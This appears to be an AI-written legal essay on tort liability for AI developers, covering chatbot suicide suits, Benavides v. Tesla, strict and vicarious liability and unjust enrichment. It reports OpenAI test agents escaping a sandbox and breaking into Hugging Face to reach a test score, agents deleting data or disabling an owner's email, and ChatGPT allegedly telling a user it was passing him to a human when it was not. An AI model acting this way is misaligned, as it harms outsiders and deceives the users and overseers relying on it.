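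Courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of an encyclopedia that gave dangerously wrong information about mushrooms. But the court suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be a product.

More recent rulings conflict on whether apps and online platforms are products. In 2022, a Florida trial court held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a case where the claimant said the app had distracted a driver. A Missouri appeals court also called Lyft's app a product in 2025. In California, a state trial judge ruled in October 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims to continue. Soon afterwards, a federal judge in California allowed product claims about particular features of those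 platforms.

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* uses the verdict to argue that California should now treat such features as products. But the jury found negligence, which suggests that claimants can sometimes win without a ruling on what counts as a product.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) object in *Operational Agency* that products law assumes a tool with little autonomy, under someone's control, and that a modern agent is neither such a tool nor a legal person. Their description of agents is fair, but it is less of an obstacle to a design claim. A maker can decide how much freedom to build into its product, so a complaint that an agent is dangerous because it has too much freedom is a complaint about its design.

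### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first major ruling on whether an AI chatbot is a product came from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The facts below are the plaintiff's allegations, which the ruling sets out at length.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which lets people talk to invented characters, was then rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with his favourite character, and killed himself.

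His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unjust enrichment. The company argued that the app was a service and invoked the constitutional protection of speech. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The judge held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Some of Garcia's complaints concerned what the characters had said about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app's design: it didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stammering.

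The line between a chatbot's design and its words is not clear. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A good lawyer could say that about almost anything a chatbot writes, by pointing to a filter the company might have added. Making a chatbot imitate human speech is also a design choice, but it shows up only in the words.

Agents fit the distinction better than chatbots do, because when an agent deletes a database or uses a stolen password, the harm doesn't come from someone reading the ideas in its output. A court that follows *Garcia* should therefore have less trouble treating such an agent as a product.

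The judge also let the claims against Google go ahead. Garcia alleged that the model had begun at Google and that Google's computing services had been essential to the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. This rule could matter in a case like PocketOS's, where one company supplied the coding tool and another the model.

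The January 2026 settlement ended the case before trial. The court gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits.

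*Garcia* is one trial judge's decision on untested facts. One of the opinions she drew on, in a case about the dating app Grindr, was a recommendation that no court had adopted before the parties ended the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins of this kind may give claimants false hope. Still, companies tend to take a claim more seriously once a judge has allowed it to proceed, and the companies in *Garcia* settled.

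### The product claims against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They claim negligence, and also that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. If this is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a safer design wasn't feasible.

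Zane Shamblin's parents sued in Los Angeles that November, after their son died at 23. They rely on both design tests. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that their proposed safer designs include ending conversations about self-harm and passing users in crisis to real help. They allege that ChatGPT told Shamblin it was handing him over to a human when it wasn't. They also say that OpenAI should have warned users about becoming psychologically dependent on the chatbot.

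By early February 2026, a San Francisco judge had agreed to coordinate 12 such suits from around California. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. The court calls them the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that name isn't a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI will probably cite the 2023 ruling from the same state court system that social media platforms are not products, although one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

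Other suits involve harm to someone who wasn't using the chatbot. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, saying that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes claims for defective design and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account closed for the time being.

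The same month, a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal case concerns his suicide and a separate state case concerns her death. Both include strict liability claims. Like the order to coordinate the California cases, this ruling was procedural and did not decide whether a chatbot is a product.

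OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

All of these suits, like *Garcia*, concern words produced by software. In some, the words allegedly harmed the reader, and in others the reader went on to harm someone else. None involves software that caused harm directly.

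### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best American example of a products liability claim about software that acts arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

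In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

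Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. The Chamber, which filed a brief for Tesla, objects to making carmakers adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the $200 million in punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

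If the verdict survives, it will help people harmed by AI agents, because the victims were bystanders who had agreed to nothing and the jury held the maker partly responsible even though a person was supposed to be supervising the system and wasn't. Many AI agents also rely on human supervision, with a user approving each risky step. People who have approved a hundred harmless steps tend to stop reading them. A claimant could therefore argue that an approval button alone is not a safe design, and that a safer one would include protections that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as keeping deleted files for a week.

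The comparison is limited because a claimant suing over a general-purpose agent would have to win arguments that the Benavides family could take for granted. Autopilot does one job, on roads where engineers and regulators have studied accidents for decades. A car is undisputedly a product, and the crash caused death and serious injury.

### A model that nobody had bought

Hugging Face could also call itself a bystander. California has allowed bystanders to bring strict products liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). But its claim lacks a sale. The 1998 Restatement applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product, and most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model.

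The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, but this probably doesn't help Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it were OpenAI's own and ran without the commercial version's safeguards, so no customer had ever received the version that did the damage. If a carmaker's employee hits a pedestrian while testing a prototype, the pedestrian would normally sue over how the company ran the test.

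Ramakrishnan considers this a basic limit of the theory and finds the same gap when someone steals a model or a developer lends one to a tester. The UK AI Security Institute's trouble with Claude Mythos 5 looks like a case of lending.

Whether products liability covers models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, may depend on why the developer released them. A company may give a model away to increase demand for something else it sells, such as computing services. Ramakrishnan thinks a court might treat that as commercial distribution, because the Restatement covers companies that hand out products for promotion. If the developer had no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly wouldn't apply.

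Courts could extend products liability to free releases made without a commercial motive. They have already extended it from sales to leases, as California did in *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970). Ramakrishnan answers that those cases still involved businesses supplying something to others. He also warns that a hobbyist who built a freely released model into a free app could then be liable too, because everyone in a chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product.

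That is a good reason for caution about open weights, but a weaker one for caution about internal use. A court could limit the extension to companies that use their own models for business, which would exempt hobbyists. This would also fix an oddity in the present rule, which makes a developer's liability stricter for selling a model with safeguards than for running a more dangerous one in-house. But the rule would then no longer depend on a product reaching anyone, so it would be simpler to call it strict liability for a dangerous activity.

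Ramakrishnan has another objection, which would remain even if the research model counted as a product. The jury would have to assess the model's design, but much of what went wrong at OpenAI was a series of decisions, such as restarting the test, that are awkward to describe as features of a product. He makes a similar point about training. Because developers discover a model's weights by automated trial and error, a claimant may have a good complaint about the lack of testing but none about the design.

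Sharkey replies, in a 2024 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, that choices about cleaning data and testing models "could be cited in support of a products liability claim." Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks the product framework can distort the importance of those choices. A claimant can usually plead negligence as well, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury that had found a car's design not defective could not also find that the company had designed it negligently. Hugging Face would therefore need to keep its complaint about the July restart clearly separate from any complaint about the model.

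He also worries that products law judges safety from the customer's side. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser they said the bomber had used. A federal appeals court rejected their design claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, if an aggressive hacking agent works as its buyer expects, the people whose computers it enters would have no claim under this expectations test. The risk-utility test is better for strangers because it can count harm to anyone.

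Abraham and Sharkey support products liability without claiming that it covers everything. Ramakrishnan is open to strict products liability for especially alarming behaviour by models that companies have released. The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Under either view, PocketOS could argue about the design of the agent it used, but Hugging Face would get little help from products liability as it stands.

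### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, includes software in its definition of a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive it replaces still governs the products behind that summer's incidents.

Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law. A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the claimant would have to persuade a court to interpret existing national law in line with the new rules.

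Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Ramakrishnan notes that the 1985 wording already referred to what "a person" may expect, which arguably protects strangers better than a test based on what customers expect. The new version also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The company can try to rebut this presumption. Herbosch points out that the EU dropped a separate plan to help people harmed by AI prove causation in fault-based claims.

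The directive may also narrow the internal-use gap. It covers a product that a company "puts into service", meaning the product's first commercial use in the EU if nobody has marketed it before. A developer that ran an unreleased agent for its own business in Europe might be covered, though a court would have to decide whether a safety test counts as commercial use. The directive does not cover free open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, and Ramakrishnan draws a similar line in American law.

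However, only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for property they use only for work or data they use professionally. The family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot could therefore sue, and so could someone whose agent erased years of family photographs. A law professor who lost his lecture notes probably couldn't, and companies such as PocketOS and Hugging Face would have to rely on another theory.

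## The case for liability without fault

A products liability claim by Hugging Face would fail mainly because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the attacking. Two other kinds of strict liability don't depend on a sale. One covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The other, vicarious liability, makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Under either, a developer could be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

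### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The judges held that someone who brings a thing onto his land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes must keep it in at his own risk. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the case to the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, but explains that English courts have since reduced the rule to a branch of private nuisance for isolated escapes from land. Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994, so it would not help a claim over the Medicare portal.

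American courts kept a broader version. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm*, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting meets both conditions, because few people do it and even a careful crew can send rock through a neighbour's roof. The previous Restatement, from 1977, gives courts six factors to weigh, including common usage, which doesn't automatically defeat a claim.

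### Would testing a hacking model qualify?

A court could well find the risk highly significant when a developer runs thousands of agents with strong hacking ability and turns off their safety filters, as OpenAI did. An agent that can break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital, where people could die. After July 2026, no large developer can plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable. OpenAI can more plausibly say this about its own test, which came before any known attack of this kind.

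The rule covers only physical harm, so Hugging Face would probably lose on that point alone. Victims of a future attack that shut down hospital equipment might meet this requirement.

The requirement that the risk remain despite reasonable care is awkward for claimants. Hugging Face's best evidence of negligence, such as the missing alarms and the restart after two days of repairs, suggests that reasonable care would have prevented the breach. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable for a spill from a railway tank car because ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. OpenAI could make the same argument. But if it answers the negligence claim by saying that nobody could have stopped the agents, it helps to prove that the test was abnormally dangerous. A claimant should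 therefore plead both negligence and strict liability.

Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how the court describes it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, but the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common even where one company does all of it, because the wires reach most homes. A developer would argue that chatbots are common for the same reason. A claimant should define the activity narrowly, as testing agents' hacking abilities with their safeguards off, because that activity does not extend into people's homes.

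Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more developers build dangerous models. He quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese models with comparable hacking abilities would be openly available within 18 months. If so, the rule could stop applying to an activity just as more people take it up.

Courts have also generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a handgun maker because the danger came from misuse of the gun. A developer whose customer uses its model for a crime could rely on that case, but a developer that runs the agents itself could not. Products liability covers sellers but not those who only use a product, so this rule fits internal testing better.

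### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the leading advocate of liability without fault, begins *Your AI Breaks It?* with a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The owner must pay, however good the cage was, and Weil argues that the developers of the most advanced AI should be liable in a similar way. Renee Henson reaches the same conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, partly because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do.

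Weil's *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript, argues that in negligence cases courts assess how carefully a company carries out an activity, not whether it should do so at all. Economists illustrate the problem with a lorry driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier. He exposes more pedestrians to danger, but hardly any court would call that negligent. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the long route only when the view was worth the extra risk. Under strict liability, a developer would likewise have to consider whether a test was worth running.

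Ramakrishnan replies that courts overlook the driver's choice because society accepts the risks of ordinary driving. Society has not accepted the release of AI systems that may behave dangerously in ways nobody can predict, so he expects juries to be much less forgiving.

Weil also makes an argument about causation in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the latest version of his main paper, which the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027. A negligence claimant must link the harm to the developer's carelessness, which is difficult when nobody can trace why the model acted as it did. Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove that link.

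Ramakrishnan expects judges to be lenient here and cites failure-to-warn cases, in which many courts presume that the user would have heeded a warning. A defendant can still contest such a presumption. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to show only that the test caused the break-in, and the dispute over the decision of 27 June would no longer matter.

Weil doesn't claim that the law has reached this point. He calls for three changes to it in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), published three months after the breach became public.

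### Punitive damages for a disaster nobody could pay for

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Strict liability alone wouldn't deal with this danger, because a developer has no financial reason to fear damages beyond what it owns. He therefore proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, describes these smaller accidents as "nearly catastrophic".

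Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing programme has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $50 million, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the accident is $500,000 a year, while that of the disaster is $100 million a year. Almost all the danger therefore lies in an event for which the developer could never pay. Leaving aside the small part it could pay, the extra award when the accident happens would be:

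Punitive damages = (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) ÷ chance of accident

That is $100 million divided by 1%, or $10 billion, on top of the $50 million in compensation. If the developer expects this, its expected yearly liability rises by $100 million, equal to the risk it could previously ignore.

Weil would allow these damages even without human malice or recklessness, a sharp break with current law. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance and would put part of the punitive award into a fund for AI safety. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required insurance would increase with the model's dangerous capabilities. Both measures need legislation. Legislation would also let developers know the rule in advance, whereas a court can announce it only after someone has been hurt.

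The award depends heavily on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. If it is 1 in 10 million, the punitive damages fall from $10 billion to $100 million. Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by at least as large a factor, and a jury would have to choose between them.

The Constitution is another obstacle. The $10 billion award is 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times or more would be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Most of Weil's award would concern people who have not yet been injured. His supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could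 have done much more harm. But the defendant in *TXO* had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants the award to be available even when the defendant has not.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a disaster any less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this risk and argues that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. A company would then pay more for an accident if preventing it would also have reduced the chance of a disaster. The Hugging Face breach looks like such a case, since better containment would also help against a much worse escape. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, also treats the breach as a warning, although the stolen data was fairly harmless. But Weil concedes that his scheme can't do much about a disaster that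 comes without warning from smaller, more likely incidents.

Economic theory gives him some support. In a model by Chen, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can discourage them from giving AI products too much autonomy, which can leave society better off even if research suffers. But regulation can work better than liability in the model when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks.

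### Objections to a general strict rule

Henderson (2026) objects in *Rethinking Robot Liability* that AI activities are too varied for one rule. For example, an AI-enabled treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot.

This is a good objection to strict liability for all AI, but Weil's proposal concerns advanced systems. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, is narrower still. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable only for catastrophic harm.

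Narrowing the rule requires a threshold. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model is abnormally dangerous if it can attack infrastructure by itself, find flaws in sophisticated code, or find flaws only in simple code. In his view, a court could answer only by comparing risks and benefits, which negligence law already does. He is right about courts, but a legislature can pick a threshold and accept that it is somewhat arbitrary, as it does with speed limits.

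Henderson's deeper objection is that no current theory of tort law justifies one system for AI and another for everything else. If a self-driving van and an otherwise identical human-driven van each injure a pedestrian, it is hard to explain why only the pedestrian hit by the self-driving van should recover without proving fault. *Just Strict Liability* offers an answer based on what people in a community owe one another. On this view, a company that hands a task to a machine unable to perceive and respond as a person would has knowingly withheld human care, and should pay for the resulting harm even if delegating the task was reasonable. This would justify treating the two pedestrians differently, but it would also cover many ordinary machines, so it doesn't support a rule limited to the most dangerous AI.

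Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability ignores benefits to outsiders also applies when people misuse a model. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, although teaching programming is useful and the thief chose to steal. Even hacking skills are useful, since people who defend networks need them.

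*Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports a model by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, in which a provider sells the same AI to ordinary businesses, attackers and defenders. In the model, compensating victims weakens their defences and so increases attackers' profits, while a higher price for the AI drives away some productive users. In one version, with a monopoly provider and fixed access to AI for cybersecurity, full liability is never the best rule if the service is worth providing.

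Weil, among others, would answer this with subsidies for useful AI. For agents, a better answer is to apply strict liability only to what the developer's own agents do without a human wrongdoer. That rule would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the programming teacher or Gans's attackers. It would still discourage some useful testing.

Finally, courts have rarely added new activities to the category, and negligence now covers most of the cases that *Rylands* once did. Weil grants that adding software would be a significant extension, though he thinks it fits the category's purpose. A trial judge is unlikely to extend the category when the claimant has also pleaded negligence and may win on that claim.

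### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability applies even to an employer that chose, trained and supervised the employee well. Scholars including Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis have proposed similar rules for AI. Under these rules, the company behind an AI agent would be liable if the agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it.

Counting an AI agent's act as the company's could cover losses that negligence leaves out. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a shop's security agent that locks the doors on an innocent customer. Carelessly causing someone's detention is generally not a tort, but deliberately detaining someone without good reason is. If the agent's act counted as the company's, the customer would have a claim. Hugging Face could similarly argue that a human who broke into its computers would have committed an intentional tort.

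An employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, but an AI system has no legal duties to break. Alexander, Simon and Pinard report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that the law classes AI systems as objects, which have neither rights nor duties, wherever it has ruled on the matter. Giving AI systems legal personality would be a drastic solution, and Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject it in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026).

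It also isn't necessary, since a tiger's owner is liable for the harm it does even though a tiger owes nobody a duty. A court or legislature could ask whether the agent's act would have been a tort if a person had done it and, if so, hold the company liable. This is easiest for deliberate acts. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

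Carelessness is harder to establish because a court would need a standard for a reasonably careful AI. Some scholars would compare its error rate with that of human professionals. But if nearly every doctor comes to rely on the same diagnostic model, its error rate will become the profession's, and the model will never look careless by that standard. If an agent that runs a whole house causes a fire, a court may have no comparable human to measure it against.

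The claimant must also show that the wrong fell within the scope of the job. Under the Restatement of agency law, an employee's act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employer can be liable even if the employee broke its rules. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who obstructed a rival's bus against orders, because he was still doing his job, though badly. Hugging Face would say that OpenAI's agents were likewise trying to complete the task OpenAI had set them. OpenAI would reply that cheating defeats the purpose of a test. Hugging Face has the better argument, since the agents were trying to get the score that OpenAI had told them to pursue.

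Ramakrishnan's main objection is that the theory focuses on the model's behaviour instead of the developer's. Suppose a model says that a poisonous mushroom is safe. If it made up the answer, a court might call it careless. If it relied on a bad database that the developer had supplied, the model might have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability for its own mistake. The theory also no longer applies once users download an open-weight model, because the model then no longer acts for its developer.

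Supporters can answer that the victim could still sue the developer for negligence over the database. Ramakrishnan accepts that the two kinds of liability could coexist, but worries that the combination would distort safety decisions. A developer might train a model to refuse suspicious requests so that the model looked careful, even if checking users' identities would prevent more harm.

### What courts have accepted

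Neither route is established in AI cases. Ramakrishnan implies this by stating that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers, and the best-known rulings rest on other grounds. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed claims for defective design and negligence. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its own failure to take care, without treating the chatbot as an employee.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, whose software screened applications, had acted as the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law. But the alleged agent was Workday, a legal person with its own duties, not its software.

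## The case for unjust enrichment

Unlike negligence, products liability and strict liability, which all depend on the claimant's loss, unjust enrichment depends on the defendant's gain. Courts have long allowed unjust enrichment claims over mistaken payments and stolen property, and some legal scholars now want courts to allow them against technology companies that profit from harms too widely spread to value in money.

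In *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (April 2024), Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan apply unjust enrichment to social media. They argue that platforms recommend divisive, false and dangerous posts because these keep people online, where they see more advertisements. A user whom the algorithm has left slightly angrier or worse informed could hardly prove a loss worth suing over, but the platform has records of what advertisers paid. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan therefore want courts to take the profit, so that the harmful practice is no longer profitable.

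### Taking the profit out of harmful algorithms

The proposal covers three kinds of case. One is discrimination that is already illegal, such as showing job advertisements only to men. Platforms can charge more for precise targeting, and Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would treat any profit from illegal targeting as unjust.

Another is the exploitation of vulnerable people. A platform earns more when a dangerous "challenge" spreads among teenagers, such as restricting their own breathing until they pass out. It may also sell advertising to people who prey on others. According to a Facebook report cited by Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, the company sold more than $150,000 of advertisements that facilitated human trafficking.

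The broadest category is content that damages society as a whole, such as disinformation and material that pushes people towards political extremes. They cite a finding by the magazine *Wired* that Facebook's parent company made at least $30.3 million between July 2018 and April 2022 from advertisements placed by deceptive accounts it later removed.

They claim four advantages for this approach. Taking the whole profit removes the reason for the conduct, even when victims could prove only part of the harm. The gain is also easier to calculate than the harm, because it is already in money and in one company's accounts. Judges can apply a flexible standard case by case, which is harder for a platform to escape by adjusting its algorithm than a detailed regulation is. Finally, many claimants could sue, including attorneys general, campaign groups and users, though users would need to sue together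 because the profit from each is tiny.

The calculation is harder than these figures make it look. For the trafficking advertisements, a court only has to add up the invoices. But most of a platform's revenue comes from ordinary advertisements, and a court would have to estimate how much less time people would have spent online with a gentler algorithm. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that courts make calculations like this every day. Courts do so in commercial cases about lost profits, but in those cases they usually know exactly which conduct was wrongful.

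The flexibility of unjust enrichment also makes liability harder to predict. A company can find out whether an advertisement breaks discrimination law, but it can't look up how much political division makes a profit unjust. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan accept that the threshold should be high and leave judges to determine it.

### From deepfakes to agents

In *Unreal and Unjust*, Gordon-Tapiero (2025) later applied the idea to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Victims often can't identify the person who made a deepfake, and American law largely protects the platforms that host it, but the company that built the tool is usually easy to find. The paper lists four ways that company gains: its market value rises, it saves money by leaving out safeguards such as watermarks, it collects users' prompts as training data, and it sells subscriptions.

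These gains differ greatly in how closely they relate to the harm. Subscription fees from people who make sexual deepfakes come directly from the abuse. OpenAI's valuation, which she puts at $300 billion in March 2025, reflects everything the company does, and a court would struggle to determine how much of it came from deepfakes. She says that claims based on harm will sometimes suit a victim better than unjust enrichment.

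In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero (2025) recommends products liability for chatbots that act as friends or partners. She and two co-authors have also proposed products liability for deepfakes. So even the main supporters of unjust enrichment use it alongside products liability. Unjust enrichment adds most where no identifiable person can prove a loss.

The idea appeared in *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper about AI agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. For the paper, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. In one of eleven case studies, an agent disabled its owner's email while trying to protect someone else's secret.

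In a short review of legal work, Shapira and colleagues name products liability and unjust enrichment as the two main doctrines under which scholars would hold developers liable for agents. For unjust enrichment, they cite articles by two of their coauthors, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan. They report the proposal but do not test it on their case studies. They also leave out much of the field, since Ramakrishnan relies mainly on negligence and Weil on strict liability.

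An unjust enrichment claim would fit some of the case studies better than others. The owner of the disabled email lost something, but nobody obviously gained, since the agent ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with open weights, inside free software called OpenClaw. Other agents started processes with no end point that used up computing resources. If a developer charges by usage, a runaway agent brings it money at the user's expense, which is much closer to a classic claim. But the contract between the developer and the user would normally settle who pays, and courts seldom allow an unjust enrichment claim over something that a valid contract already covers.

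### A mistaken payment and a theft

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), a claimant must prove that the defendant received a benefit, that the benefit came at the claimant's expense, and that keeping it would be unjust.

A defendant can be liable for unjust enrichment without having done anything wrong. Suppose a bank pays $10,000 into the wrong account. The account holder honestly thinks it is a gift from a relative, invests it and makes $2,000. The holder must return the $10,000 but can usually keep the $2,000. If the holder had instead spent the money on an expensive holiday, a defence called change of position might excuse them from repaying some or all of it.

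A thief who took $10,000 and made $2,000 with it would have to hand over all $12,000. This remedy, called disgorgement, is meant to deter wrongdoing, since a thief who could keep the $2,000 would have a reason to steal. New York's highest court relied on a similar principle in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), when it refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned.

The Restatement reserves disgorgement of profits mainly for conscious wrongdoers, people who know they are violating the claimant's rights or knowingly risk doing so. The claimant need not have lost anything. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), a Kentucky landowner ran tours of a cave that extended under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no entrance to the cave and couldn't have used it, but the state's highest court still awarded him a share of the profits.

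In a case like that, the gain comes "at the expense of" the neighbour because the landowner violated the neighbour's legal rights. This reasoning supports Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's argument about discrimination, since people whom an advertiser illegally excludes already have a right not to be excluded. It is weaker support for their argument about political division, because no individual has a legal right to a less divided society.

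### What did OpenAI gain from the breach?

OpenAI says the attack didn't improve the agents' test scores, and false scores would have been useless to a company that wants to measure its models. Hugging Face could answer that the break-in taught OpenAI a great deal about what its models could do against a real company's defences. Companies pay security firms for exercises of that kind. But a court would find it hard to price an exercise that nobody commissioned, and OpenAI has published much of what it learned.

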